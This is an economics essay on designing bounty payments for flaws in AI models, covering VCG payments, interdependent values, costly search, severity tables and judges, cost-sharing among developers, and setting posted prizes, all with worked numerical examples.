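Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki (2008), in *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions*, let each bidder's information affect the others. Bidder i values the object at

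θᵢ + α × (the sum of the other bidders' θ),

where θᵢ is what bidder i can learn by investigating and α measures interdependence. If α is 0, values are private, and if α is 1, the object is worth the same to everyone. Keeping the old figures as the values of θ, with the rival's at $60,000, and setting α at 0.5 gives:

| What the firm learns | Licence's value to the firm | Licence's value to the rival |
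|---|---|---|
| Good news (θ = $100,000) | $130,000 | $110,000 |
| Bad news (θ = $20,000) | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Nothing (average θ = $60,000) | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Without the survey, the licence yields $90,000 whoever gets it. With the survey, it yields $130,000 or $70,000, an average of $100,000, so the survey is worth $10,000 to society. But it is still worth $20,000 to the firm, because half the time the news is good and the firm gains $40,000. It wins a licence worth $130,000 and pays $90,000, which is what the licence would be worth to it if its θ only just matched the rival's. If the survey costs $15,000, the firm commissions it and society loses $5,000.

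The price stays at $90,000 because if it rose with the firm's own report, the firm would understate its good news. But the good news also raises the licence's value to the rival to $110,000, so the firm pays $20,000 less than the licence would be worth to the rival. In this model, the social gain from one more bidder's information is always (1 − α) times the private gain. If α were −0.5, so that good news for one bidder was bad news for the other, the survey would still be worth $20,000 to the firm but $30,000 to society. The firm would then turn down a survey costing $25,000, even though its benefit to society would exceed its cost.

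Bergemann and Välimäki also give general conditions under which every mechanism that makes the best use of information leads a participant to acquire too much or too little of it. The conditions depend on whether payoffs are supermodular or submodular. A payoff is supermodular in two quantities if raising one makes an increase in the other more valuable, and submodular if it makes the increase less valuable. With α at 0.5, the rival loses $110,000 by missing the licence when the firm has good news and $70,000 when it has bad news, so the rival's payoff is submodular in the firm's news and the firm's chance of winning, and the firm learns too much. With α at −0.5, the losses are $10,000 and $50,000, so the payoff is supermodular and the firm learns too little.

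These comparisons hold the other bidders' decisions fixed. Bergemann and colleagues show that when α is positive, too many bidders also investigate in equilibrium, because each bidder who investigates makes investigating less attractive to the others. The excess incentive grows with α and shrinks as more bidders become informed. But they also construct an example with α = 0.5 in which the object is worth allocating only if both bidders investigate and get good results. Neither gains by investigating alone, so the bidders can end up learning too little even though values are positively interdependent.

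Li (2017), in *Efficient Mechanisms with Information Acquisition*, finds that the conflict may disappear when interdependence is low or there are many bidders. Otherwise, making the allocation less sensitive to small differences can help, for example by accepting bids only at fixed levels, because bidders then gain less from learning a little more. Severity bands in a bounty programme could have a similar effect, since a researcher gains nothing by showing that a flaw is slightly worse than others in its band. However, Li's proof covers bidders for a single object and does not establish how wide the bands should be.

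### Correlated finds and informative failures

Researchers' results can be correlated even when values are private. Suppose the flaw in the running example is equally likely to be easy, so that each search succeeds 90% of the time, or hard, so that each succeeds 10% of the time. Each researcher still has a 50% chance of finding it. But if both search at once, Ben is the only finder 9% of the time, compared with 25% when their results were independent. His search therefore adds $9,000 on average, which is also his expected payment, since he receives the flaw payment only when he finds the flaw and Ana misses it. The developer doesn't need to know how strong the correlation is. The proof still holds because Ana's effort doesn't affect what Ben finds.

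The proof fails when researchers take turns and one failure changes what the next researcher should do. In the previous section, taking turns raised the expected net gain to $30,000 because Ben's chance of success stayed at 50% after Ana failed. When a flaw may be easy or hard to find, Ana's failure makes it 90% likely that the flaw is hard, which lowers Ben's chance to 18%. His search is worth an expected $18,000 but costs $30,000, so he should not search.

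Ana's failed search saves the $12,000 that Ben would have lost on average, but she is paid nothing for this because she has no flaw to report, so she may search too little. Suppose searching costs her $27,000, and Ben would search if she did not. Her search produces $50,000 on average, while Ben's would produce a net gain of $20,000, so hers adds $30,000, which is more than it costs.

Ana's expected payment is lower. A flaw she finds is probably easy to find, and Ben would have found it 82% of the time, for an average net gain of $52,000. Her report therefore adds $48,000. She has a 50% chance of earning that, so she expects $24,000 and does not search. This leaves out the $12,000 saving that occurs when she fails, which is worth $6,000 given her 50% chance of failing.

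The developer cannot fix this by paying $12,000 for a failed search. Ana would make more by collecting that money without searching than by searching honestly, which would net her only $3,000 on average. Ben would believe she had searched and stay out, so nobody would search.

Charging for the first turn would work. If Ana pays $20,000, the net gain Ben would otherwise have produced, and receives the full $100,000 for finding a flaw, she expects to gain $3,000 by searching. If she takes the turn and doesn't search, she loses $20,000. But independent researchers are unlikely to accept such an entry fee. A developer that hosts the tests could check query logs instead, though a researcher could easily fill them with automated queries.

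Economists have designed dynamic VCG mechanisms for sequential inspections. According to *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016), participants report their costs and the values they might discover, and a planner tells them when to inspect. Each then pays the expected loss that their participation causes the others. The paper describes this mechanism as unlikely to be used in practice and favours a descending-price auction. The planner orders inspections using a rule from the economist Martin Weitzman. That rule also treats inspection results as independent, so it does not fit flaws whose difficulty is unknown.

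### Repairs and what they assume

Where values remain interdependent, one approach is to make the shared information public before applying VCG. *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) gives an example with three bidders and two equally likely states of the world. Each bidder has a private signal about which state holds. The bidders report their signals, and the mechanism announces the resulting odds before holding a Vickrey auction. Because everyone now relies on the same public odds, the auction has private values. To encourage honest reports, the mechanism rewards each bidder whose reported signal is in the majority.

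A developer could use the same idea to ask three researchers whether a flaw is serious. If each researcher's judgement is right 90% of the time and the other two answer honestly, an honest answer is in the majority 91% of the time and a false one 27% of the time. If the developer paid $1,000 for each answer in the majority, an honest researcher would earn $640 more on average than one who lies.

McLean and Postlewaite take the signals as given, but researchers have to work to form a judgement. Someone who guesses is in the majority 59% of the time, so the reward would have to exceed $3,125 to justify $1,000 of work. The method also requires that signals tend to agree and that each participant is unlikely to change the odds much. If all three researchers always answer "serious", they all collect the reward without looking at the flaw.

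Another approach is to wait for better evidence before setting payments. Mezzetti (2004), *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proposes a mechanism in which the outcome comes first, participants then observe what it is worth to them, and payments come last. In a later paper with the same main title, Mezzetti explains that participants report their private signals before the decision and their actual payoffs after it.

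In the licence example, the firm would receive whatever the rival turned out to gain, minus an amount the firm cannot influence. Before that deduction, the firm's payoff would average $100,000 with the survey ($130,000 after good news and $70,000 after bad news) and $90,000 without it. The survey would therefore be worth $10,000 to the firm, the same as its value to society.

Kunimoto and Zhang (2019), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, note that in a generalised version of this mechanism, honesty in both rounds is an equilibrium, the decision is efficient and the payments balance. But *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* points out that in the second round, a participant's payment does not depend on the payoff they report, so they have no positive reason to report it truthfully. The paper proposes a modified mechanism that gives them one.

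For AI flaws, the larger difficulty is that the value of a repair is harm that never happens. A developer could count attempts to exploit the flaw after fixing it, but attackers may give up or move elsewhere. If payment depended on this count, the researcher would have to wait months for the money, and the developer, which would do the counting, would gain by reporting a low number. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) shows how a designer can use information it already has to align incentives without a second round of reports. A developer's records of how customers use the affected feature could serve as that information.

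A third approach is to check each participant's report against what others have observed. *Mechanism Design with Information Acquisition* (Bikhchandani and Obara, 2011) makes payments depend on other participants' signals. In every possible state, each participant's expected payment reflects the effect of their report on everyone else. Their payoff therefore follows total welfare, which gives them the right incentives both to learn and to report honestly. The mechanism works even when participants learn covertly and their values are interdependent. It works for almost any pattern of correlation, provided the others' signals can take at least as many combinations as there are possible states. It cannot check a report if nobody else has observed anything.

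*First Best Implementation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Larionov, Pham and colleagues, 2022) goes further, showing that a designer can implement any decision rule at no information cost to the participants if there are at least four of them and they start from the same beliefs. However, Bergemann and colleagues observe that mechanisms of this kind depend on fine details of how participants' information is related. A developer would need to know how often Ben sees signs of a serious flaw when Ana does, for flaws that neither has encountered before. Bikhchandani and Obara also assume that participants can afford any payment the mechanism requires, which may not be true of independent researchers.

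### Flaws that nobody had thought of

All of these repairs assume that the developer can list the possibilities in advance, but researchers sometimes discover a kind of failure that the developer has never considered. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty. Unlike an uncertain buyer, a buyer who has never thought of a risk cannot ask about it.

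Their example shows how a standard VCG auction can fail even with private values. An object is worth 2 to one bidder and 3 to another, but the second bidder has overlooked a relevant possibility and thinks it is worth only 1. Each bids what they think the object is worth. The first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1, although the object is worth more to the second. The first bidder doesn't mention the overlooked possibility, because if they did, the second would bid 3 and win, and the first would gain nothing.

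To solve this, Pram and Schipper add rounds of communication. Participants describe their values, and a mediator sends everyone a combined list of the considerations mentioned. Participants then revise their descriptions to account for the new items. This repeats until nobody has anything to add, and the mechanism then picks the best outcome given everything raised. Payments follow VCG, with an extra reward for a participant who alone was first to bring the group to its final level of awareness. The designer cannot describe every outcome beforehand but can promise to choose efficiently given what emerges, and a court could check whether the designer kept that promise.

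A similar reward could be useful for new kinds of AI flaw. Suppose Ana invents a method of attack and uses it to find a flaw worth $10,000. The same method would reveal another flaw worth $100,000. If she reports the first flaw, Ben could use her method to find the second and collect the $100,000. She therefore has a reason to keep the method secret until she has found both. With a reward for the method itself, she would lose less by sharing it early.

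The reward works in theory because people can hide what they are aware of but cannot claim awareness they lack. Researchers can likewise withhold real flaws but cannot invent ones that pass a check. In the general mechanism, however, the other participants help fund the reward, so someone might join willingly and regret it after learning what another participant knew. In Pram and Schipper's procurement version, the buyer pays the reward, which is closer to how a bounty programme would work.

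*Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) studies one decision maker and one expert who can reveal options the decision maker had not conceived of. The decision maker commits to a contract, the expert reveals something new, and the decision maker may propose a replacement. The old contract stays in force unless the expert accepts the replacement. The process ends when the expert rejects a proposal or has nothing new to reveal.

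In one example, an investor who has not thought about exchange rates chooses an asset that gives the investor 3 and the broker 2. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor's best contract would give the investor 5 and the broker 1, so the broker would rather not explain. But if the broker can keep the original contract, the investor has to offer the broker at least 2. The best such contract gives the investor 4 and the broker 3, and both are better off than if the broker had stayed silent.

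A bounty programme could similarly promise that once a researcher has qualified for a payment, further disclosures can change its terms only with the researcher's consent. The developer could not then use a fuller explanation to reclassify the flaw as out of scope. But the expert in Piermont's model often does best by revealing information slowly to collect more along the way, and a flaw stays unfixed in the meantime. The model also assumes the expert already has the knowledge, so it does not show whether the payments would justify the time and money spent searching.

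## Who funds the payments and whether the money suffices

Bergemann and Välimäki's theorem concerns efficiency, not who funds the payments. The payments can total more or less than the repairs are worth.

### What the developer keeps

Assume at first that the developer gets the whole benefit of every repair. In the running example, if only Ana searches and finds the flaw, the developer pays her $100,000 for a repair worth $100,000 and keeps nothing. If Ben searches too, the developer expects to pay $50,000 for $75,000 of value and keep the remaining $25,000.

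When there is only one flaw to find, the developer profits only from duplicates, so it has a reason to attract too many researchers. A second researcher leaves society $5,000 worse off but the developer $25,000 better off. A developer could attract the extra researchers by hiding how many people had registered.

With two researchers, a short formula gives the developer's share. Let W(A) be the value of the repairs that Ana's reports alone would allow, W(B) the same for Ben, and W(A, B) the value with both. Ana receives W(A, B) − W(B) and Ben receives W(A, B) − W(A), which leaves the developer with

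W(A) + W(B) − W(A, B).

| What Ana and Ben report | W(A) | W(B) | W(A, B) | Total payments | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same flaw | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Flaws with partly overlapping repairs | $80,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Two unrelated flaws | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Two flaws that matter only together | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |

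*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* defines items as substitutes if their joint value is at most the sum of their separate values, and as complements if it is at least that sum. With two researchers, the developer therefore never loses money on substitutes and never makes a profit on complements.

With three or more researchers, the rule needs a stronger condition. Total payments cannot exceed the value of the repairs if each researcher's reports never add more value as other people's reports accumulate, and cannot fall below it if they never add less. In other cases, the total depends on how the reports combine. If an attack worth $100,000 to prevent needs three flaws and a different person reports each, the developer owes $300,000. If any two of the three reports would have prompted the repair, no single report is essential and the developer owes nothing.

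Complements matter in security because attackers often chain weaknesses together. In the earlier example, where Ana and Ben each search for one of a pair of flaws, the developer expects to pay $50,000 for $25,000 of value. The researchers gain $30,000 and the developer loses $25,000, so society gains $5,000.

Even a payer that breaks even has reason to leave the scheme. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) gives an example with two goods and three buyers. One buyer wants only the pair and would pay 2 for it. The other two each want a different good and value it at 2. Under VCG, those two get the goods and pay nothing, so the seller would earn more from a private deal with the first buyer. Similarly, a developer that owes Ana $100,000 for a find could approach Ben, who would search for a reward of $70,000 and leave the developer an expected $15,000.

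### Fees, caps and outside money

An entry fee can cover the loss on complements. If Ana and Ben each pay $12,500 to take part, the developer breaks even on average and each still expects to gain $2,500. The fee does not change how hard they search after paying it, because they owe it no matter what they find. But the developer has to guess what each person expects to gain, and if it sets the fee too high, people whose searches would be worthwhile won't take part. The fee also makes coordination riskier, because if Ben pays it but doesn't search, Ana loses $22,500 instead of $10,000.

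A cap on payments can deter worthwhile searches. With a cap of $70,000, Ana still searches in the running example because she expects to receive $35,000. Someone whose search cost $40,000 would not, although that search on its own would add $10,000 after its cost. A cap also changes what people look for. A 20% chance of finding a $500,000 flaw is worth twice as much to society as an even chance of finding a $100,000 flaw, but under the cap it pays $14,000 on average, while the even chance pays $35,000.

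The developer could instead cap the total, so that finders of complementary flaws share $100,000. Ana and Ben would each expect to receive $12,500 from a search that costs $10,000, so both could still be willing to search. But they would have too little reason to search harder. If Ana could raise her chance of success from 50% to 90% by spending another $15,000, the two would find both flaws 20 percentage points more often, which is worth $20,000. She would spend the money if she stood to receive the full payment, but not if she stood to receive half, because her expected payment would then rise by only $10,000. No other split solves this, because each finder must stand to receive the full $100,000 to have the right incentive, and the cap limits their combined payment to $100,000.

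Money from a government or a charitable fund doesn't change researchers' incentives, since they receive the same amount whoever provides it. But if raising each dollar in tax costs the economy more than 20 cents, raising the $25,000 to cover the loss on the pair of flaws would cost more than the $5,000 that society gains. Outside money also gives the developer less reason to keep payments low. For example, a developer and a researcher could agree to declare that a trivial flaw is worth $1 million and split what the fund pays.

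### When only the developer knows what a repair is worth

A developer that funds the rewards itself is more likely to understate what a repair is worth. It knows how many customers use a feature and what an outage would cost, and researchers mostly don't. If it owes Ana whatever value it declares, it can save $60,000 by declaring that a repair worth $100,000 is worth $40,000. Ana needs to expect more than $60,000 for finding a flaw to justify her $30,000 search, so she won't search if she foresees the low payment.

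VCG can make the developer honest too, but only by adding to the deficit. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) shows why with a small electricity market in which one participant can supply power at a cost of $1 and another values it at $3. The supplier receives $3 and the buyer pays $1, so neither can improve their price by lying. The operator is $2 short, the entire gain from the trade. If Ana searched alone, the same rule would charge the developer her $30,000 cost and pay her an average of $50,000, and someone else would have to pay the remaining $20,000.

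Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer rule avoids the problem in general. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows only their own value for an object. It assumes that the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in ranges that overlap. No mechanism can then meet all of these conditions:

- honesty is an equilibrium;
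- each side, knowing its own value, expects to gain or at least not lose by taking part;
- the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more;
- no outsider adds money.

When a developer pays someone to look for flaws, the object being traded is a search. Suppose that Ana's cost of searching is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50,000, and that the repair is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to the developer. If a search has an even chance of success, it is worth between $0 and $50,000 to the developer. For these figures, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum subsidy averaging $8,333 per potential search, which equals the average gain from the searches. Hiding Ana's effort from the payer can only make the problem worse, because the theorem applies even when the payer can see whether the seller delivers.

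Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best result the two sides can reach without a subsidy. Here, a search would go ahead only if its value to the developer exceeded its cost by at least $12,500. Ana's $30,000 search, worth $50,000, would go ahead, but a $40,000 search of the same value would not, although it would add $10,000. This rule loses 44% of the worthwhile searches but only 16% of the total gain, because the searches it loses are those with the smallest gains. A simple negotiation can achieve this result. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. Ana and the developer could negotiate this way before she started, and the developer would pay double the agreed price if she succeeded.

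The theorem does not apply if the ranges of possible costs and values don't overlap. For example, if the search could cost at most $10,000 and would be worth at least $20,000, a fixed reward of $30,000 for a find would always work. Garratt and Pycia, in a paper also called *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility depends on how people value money, and that two sufficiently risk-averse parties can trade efficiently. Independent researchers may well be that risk-averse, but a large company probably isn't.

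Another way is to sign people up before they know their own costs and values. The AGV payment, named after Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, gives each participant the average benefit that their report brings to others, rather than the actual benefit. *Truthful Mechanisms for Secure Communication in Wireless Cooperative System* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes how each participant then pays an equal share of what the others receive, so that the payments sum to zero. But a participant who already knows their own value may expect to lose money. A researcher who had just learned that a search would be expensive would refuse to join. An annual contract, signed before anyone knows what the year's searches will cost, might avoid this.

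For a funder with a fixed budget, the worst-case deficit may matter more than the average. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) adds charges that depend only on what the other side reports, while keeping honesty each side's best choice. A participant pays more when the other side is a good trading partner and is compensated when it is a bad one. With values spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, this cuts the worst-case deficit from $100,000 to $25,000 but leaves the average at $16,667. The paper also shows that larger charges, agreed before participants know their own values, can sometimes remove the deficit.

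### Judges and severity tables

A more direct remedy is to replace the developer's own declaration. An independent judge could set each repair's value after seeing the report, or the developer could publish a table in advance that assigns an amount to each severity level.

A judge does not need to be exactly right. If the judge is equally likely to value Ana's $100,000 flaw at $60,000 or $140,000, her expected payment doesn't change, and neither does her decision to search if she doesn't mind the risk. Systematic error is more harmful, and the developer can cause it by withholding the usage records that the judge needs. Judging also costs money, and a $5,000 fee that is tolerable for a $100,000 flaw is more than the entire value of a $2,000 one.

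A table is inexpensive, and researchers know what they will earn before they start. It also prevents the developer from lowering the value after seeing who found what, though the two sides can still argue about which level applies. But every flaw at a given level earns the same. If "high severity" pays $50,000 and covers flaws worth $20,000 to $150,000, researchers will look for the easiest ones. A 60% chance of finding a $20,000 flaw would earn $30,000 on average, and a 30% chance of finding a $150,000 flaw only $15,000, although the second search is worth almost four times as much to society.

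It seems sensible to use a table for most reports and a judge for appeals over large sums. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (Guo, Yang and Babar, 2020) cites a recommendation by Canfield and colleagues to let researchers negotiate the severity level of their findings. An appeal to a judge would give researchers more leverage in that negotiation.

Once a trustworthy judge has made the value public, the theorem's obstacle no longer applies to a single flaw with a single finder, and the developer can pay the full value and break even. But the developer gains nothing from the search, so it has little reason to appoint the judge unless customers, insurers or regulators insist.

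### Harm that falls on others

A judge also has to decide whose losses to count. If only $40,000 of the $100,000 loss in the running example falls on the developer and the rest falls on users and strangers, the developer will offer at most $40,000. Ana then expects no more than $20,000 from a search that costs $30,000, so she doesn't search, even though society would gain an expected net benefit of $20,000. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said that severity assessments must distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. A severity table could make that distinction, and the developer could pay for its own part while a public fund pays for the rest.

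Flaws that several developers share create the same shortfall. Suppose one jailbreak works on five companies' models and a repair is worth $20,000 to each. Ana would look for the jailbreak if she could earn the combined $100,000, but not for $20,000 from a single company. She could try to sell the report to all five, but once one company publishes its repair, the others can copy it, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

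Selling a report to each company separately is also a lot of work. Forms in the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields. Their own system, FLARE-AI, reduces this work by letting a researcher send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. But companies that all receive the report free have no reason to pay for it unless they have already agreed how to split the cost.

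### Dividing the bill

Guo and colleagues designed a way to divide the cost of buying information about a bug. A non-profit body wants to buy the information at a fixed price and share it with everyone, immediately with those who pay and later with the rest. The information's value falls steadily to zero over the bug's life, so those who wait get less from it.

In the simplest version, the body looks for the largest group of companies that each value the information at no less than an equal share of the price. If the price is $100,000 and four companies value the information at $90,000, $80,000, $26,000 and $26,000, all four pay $25,000 each and get the information immediately. If the last two valued it at only $20,000 each, the first two would pay $50,000 each and the others would get nothing until the information was worthless. The first two would still pay if the others waited for only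 62.5% of the bug's life, because immediate access would then be worth $50,000 to the second company (62.5% of $80,000).

Companies will lie if their own answers determine the wait. With the original four values, the shortest workable wait is also 62.5%, and the first two companies pay $50,000 each. If the second instead claimed a value of $26,000, the wait would lengthen until all four preferred to pay, and that company would get the same immediate access for $25,000. Guo and colleagues prevent this by tossing a coin to put each company in one of two groups and using each group's answers to set the other group's wait. No company can then gain by lying, and the payments exactly cover the price whenever the body buys the bug.

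In exchange, the longest wait, averaged over the coin tosses, can be up to four times what it would be if everyone told the truth under the shortest-wait rule. This limit holds only if no company values the information at more than its full price and at least one would not pay under the shortest-wait rule. In calculations with ten participants whose values clustered around half the price, the longest wait averaged 54% of the bug's life with two groups and 15% under the simplest version, which also gives participants no reason to lie and balances its budget. The simplest version therefore looks like the better starting point when values are fairly similar.

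The scheme can still fail to buy a bug that is worth buying. If a bug costs $100,000 and is worth $60,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 to four companies, they would gain $120,000 between them, but no group of them can split the price equally without some company paying more than the bug is worth to it. The delay also leaves the non-payers' users exposed, which is a serious drawback when the flaw is dangerous. The model takes the bug's price as given, so it determines who pays the researcher but not whether the payment was large enough to justify the search. Guo and colleagues also note, drawing on earlier work by Kannan and Telang, that a commercial broker running the scheme would gain by leaking bugs, because attacks on non-subscribers make a subscription more attractive.

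Developers may undervalue repairs even when all the benefits go to their paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms. The provider chooses its safety investment before bargaining with each firm over fees. In the main version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents, so the provider benefits from a safer language model only through higher fees. Since bargaining gives it only part of the gain, it may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. If a repair saved the firms $100,000 and the provider could recover half of that in fees, it would pay a researcher no more than $50,000.

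Firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. A firm's own work protects only that firm, but the provider's work makes every firm safer, so the firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider to do more. The way they bargain prevents this, but they could overcome this obstacle by contributing jointly to the provider's bounty fund.

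Tsoy also compares ways for a regulator to raise investment. Fines for accidents raise it without public money, but they reduce companies' profits and could slow AI adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, and the regulator could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. For bounties, a fine equal to the harm suffered by outsiders would raise what a repair is worth to the developer from $40,000 to the full $100,000. Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, so it is of little use for flaws such as jailbreaks for biological weapons, where the harm could far exceed what a developer could pay.

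## Setting a posted bounty or prize instead

A posted bounty is much simpler to run than the flaw payment, because the developer doesn't have to work out what anyone else would have reported. The hard part is choosing the amount.

### Why a full-value prize attracts too much search

Setting the prize at the value of the repair, the obvious choice, can lead to too much searching. In the running example, a winner-takes-all prize of $100,000 leads both researchers to search, just as equal shares would. Each expects to receive $37,500 from a search that costs $30,000, but the second search adds only $25,000 in expected value.

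The other $12,500 that Ben expects comes out of Ana's expected payment, which falls from $50,000 to $37,500 when he joins. A winner-takes-all prize pays Ben for beating Ana to a flaw that she would have reported anyway.

A smaller prize solves the problem here. Searching alone is worthwhile if the prize exceeds $60,000, and joining another searcher is worthwhile only if it exceeds $80,000. Any prize between those figures attracts exactly one researcher, provided Ana and Ben can settle who will search. But the developer can work out this range only if it knows what searching costs them.

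### The efficient prize when costs are private

In the *Crowdsearch* model, researchers know only the distribution of other people's costs. The prize goes to one finder at random, which is equivalent to paying the first report if all finders are equally quick. The model suits a contest with a fixed window better than a year-round programme. Gray Swan, which runs AI red-teaming competitions, is holding one such contest, a three-week public bounty for attacks that hijack AI agents through planted text. Several AI developers are jointly sponsoring it, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

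Gersbach and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium each researcher searches only if their cost is below some threshold. Under conditions that make the equilibrium unique, everyone uses the same threshold t, which satisfies

t = V × [1 − (1 − qF(t))ⁿ] / [nF(t)],

where V is the prize, n is the number of people invited, q is a searcher's chance of success and F(t) is the chance that a person's cost is below t. The fraction is the chance that someone finds the flaw divided by the expected number of searchers, so it is each searcher's chance of winning. A researcher whose cost is exactly t breaks even.

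Suppose that Ana's and Ben's costs are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $60,000. If Ben searches whenever his cost is below t, he finds the flaw with probability t/120,000. Ana's search then adds $50,000 × (1 − t/120,000), because it matters only when Ben fails. The efficient threshold is the cost that equals this benefit:

t = $50,000 × (1 − t/120,000), so t ≈ $35,300.

Under a prize, Ana loses only half of the cases in which both succeed, so she searches up to

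t = 0.5 × V × (1 − t/240,000).

With a prize V of $100,000, the threshold t is about $41,400. The efficient threshold is $35,300, so researchers whose costs lie between the two thresholds search when they shouldn't. Setting t to $35,300 and solving for V gives a prize of about $82,800.

| Payment rule | Researchers search if their cost is below | Chance of discovery | Expected payout | Developer keeps | Net gain to society |
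|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 prize | $41,400 | 57% | $57,100 | $0 | $28,500 |
| $82,800 prize | $35,300 | 50% | $41,500 | $8,700 | $29,400 |
| VCG payment | $35,300 | 50% | $41,500 | $8,700 | $29,400 |
| $45,300 prize | $20,700 | 32% | $14,300 | $17,200 | $24,400 |

The $82,800 prize and the VCG payment cost the same on average. The VCG rule pays $100,000 when exactly one researcher finds the flaw, which happens 41.5% of the time. The prize pays $82,800 whenever anyone finds it, which happens 50% of the time.

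The totals match because both rules pay only for results. A researcher whose search costs $35,300 breaks even, so they must expect to be paid $35,300. The payment doesn't depend on the cost of searching, so a researcher who could search for $5,000 also expects $35,300. On average 1.18 researchers search, and 1.18 × $35,300 is about $41,500. Any other rule that paid only for results and led the same people to search would cost the same.

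In other respects, the prize has advantages over VCG. The developer can pay the first report at once instead of waiting to learn whether someone else would have found the flaw. Ana and Ben gain nothing by hiding a duplicate, because the developer pays $82,800 either way. A searcher is paid 43% of the time, compared with 35% under VCG, which matters to people who live on this income. With costs spread this widely, each rule has only one equilibrium, so the coordination problem that VCG created when costs were known disappears.

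### What a developer would choose to pay

A developer that gets the whole benefit of the repair but maximizes its own profit would post a prize of about $45,300. Compared with the efficient prize, the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 32%, and society loses about $5,000.

The developer sets the prize below the efficient level because it cannot offer more to one researcher alone. To attract someone whose search costs $21,000 instead of $20,000, it has to raise the prize for everybody, including people who would have searched anyway. The developer counts that increase as a cost, but for society it is only a transfer. In this example, the developer would choose the efficient prize only if the repair were worth $200,000 to it. If $60,000 of the harm fell on other people, so that the repair was worth only $40,000 to the developer, it would post a prize of $19,200 and the chance of discovery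 would be 15%.

Higher prizes bring in more search, at least in conventional security. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that Google received more high-value bugs after it raised its rewards in July 2024.

### How many people to invite

A larger crowd is more likely to include someone with a low cost, but each member is less likely to win, so each person's threshold falls. In the running example, adding a third invitee while keeping the prize at $100,000 raises the chance of discovery from 57% to 66%.

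The second effect can be stronger. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, scaled to a $100,000 prize, every search succeeds, but half of the potential researchers have search costs above $96,600. With two invitees, each searches 17% of the time, and the chance of discovery is 31.1%. Adding a third lowers each invitee's chance of searching to 11% and the chance of discovery to 29.2%. This drop is small even in an example built to show it, and it disappears when the flaw is hard enough to find, so few developers need to worry about it for the flaws that matter most.

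Inviting everyone doesn't guarantee a discovery either. Suppose the prize is $100,000, each search has an even chance of success, and each person's cost of searching is equally likely to be anywhere from $25,000 to $125,000. The chance of discovery is 48% with ten people, 74% with a hundred and 79% with a thousand, but it never passes 80%. However large the crowd, at most about 3.2 people search on average, because anyone else would expect to lose money. If some people would search without pay, out of curiosity or for the reputation, the chance does approach 100% as the crowd grows.

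The prize in this example is too large. With an unlimited crowd, it attracts 3.2 searches at $25,000 each, for a total cost of about $80,000. An 80% chance of finding a $100,000 flaw is also worth $80,000, so the excess searching uses up the entire benefit. The efficient number of searchers is 1.4 on average, which gives a 50% chance of discovery and a net gain of $15,300. A prize of about $69,300 would attract that number.

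A developer maximising its own profit would post the same $69,300. In an unlimited crowd, almost everyone who searches has a cost close to the $25,000 minimum, so researchers earn no more than their costs and the developer keeps the whole net gain. Its interests then match society's, as long as it also bears all the harm. This favours opening a bounty to the public when many people have the necessary skills. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks in specialised biology, where the number of capable researchers may be closer to two than to a thousand.

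Other models support lowering the prize as the crowd grows. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers choose how hard to work, and each puts in less effort when more people are looking for the same kind of vulnerability. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* identifies cases in which a firm should cut its bounty as participation increases, and others in which the best bounty rises over some ranges of participation and falls over others.

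Some programmes instead limit who can take part. Longpre and colleagues list Anthropic's bounty for model safety, run through HackerOne, as open only to invited researchers. Gersbach and colleagues show that inviting only people with good records, the natural choice, can raise or lower the chance of discovery, for the same reason that changing the number of participants can.

### One prize or several

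Gersbach and colleagues prove that, for a given total of prize money, a single prize makes discovery most likely and equal prizes for every possible finder make it least likely. A second prize pays out only when two people succeed, so money set aside for it often does nothing to attract searchers.

The developer may still earn more by splitting the money. In an example with two researchers, the flaw is worth $200,000, searching costs each researcher between $0 and $100,000, and searches always succeed. A single $100,000 prize leaves the developer an expected $88,900, while prizes of $75,000 and $25,000 leave it $96,000. The split helps only because $100,000 was too much to offer. A single prize of $66,700 would leave the developer $100,000. A developer that is free to choose the amount never needs a second prize to reward duplicates.

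### What the designer has to know

To make a VCG payment, the developer needs to know what the repairs are worth. To set the efficient prize, it also needs to know how many people are considering a search, how likely they are to succeed and how their costs are spread. In the running example, the efficient prize would fall from $82,800 to about $63,800 if five people were considering the search instead of two.

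Setting the prize moderately wrong loses little, because small changes in it affect only researchers whose searches are worth roughly what they cost. For example, posting $82,800 when there were actually five people would lose about $1,600 of a possible net gain of $43,500. Large errors, such as offering the full value to an unlimited crowd, can lose the entire gain.

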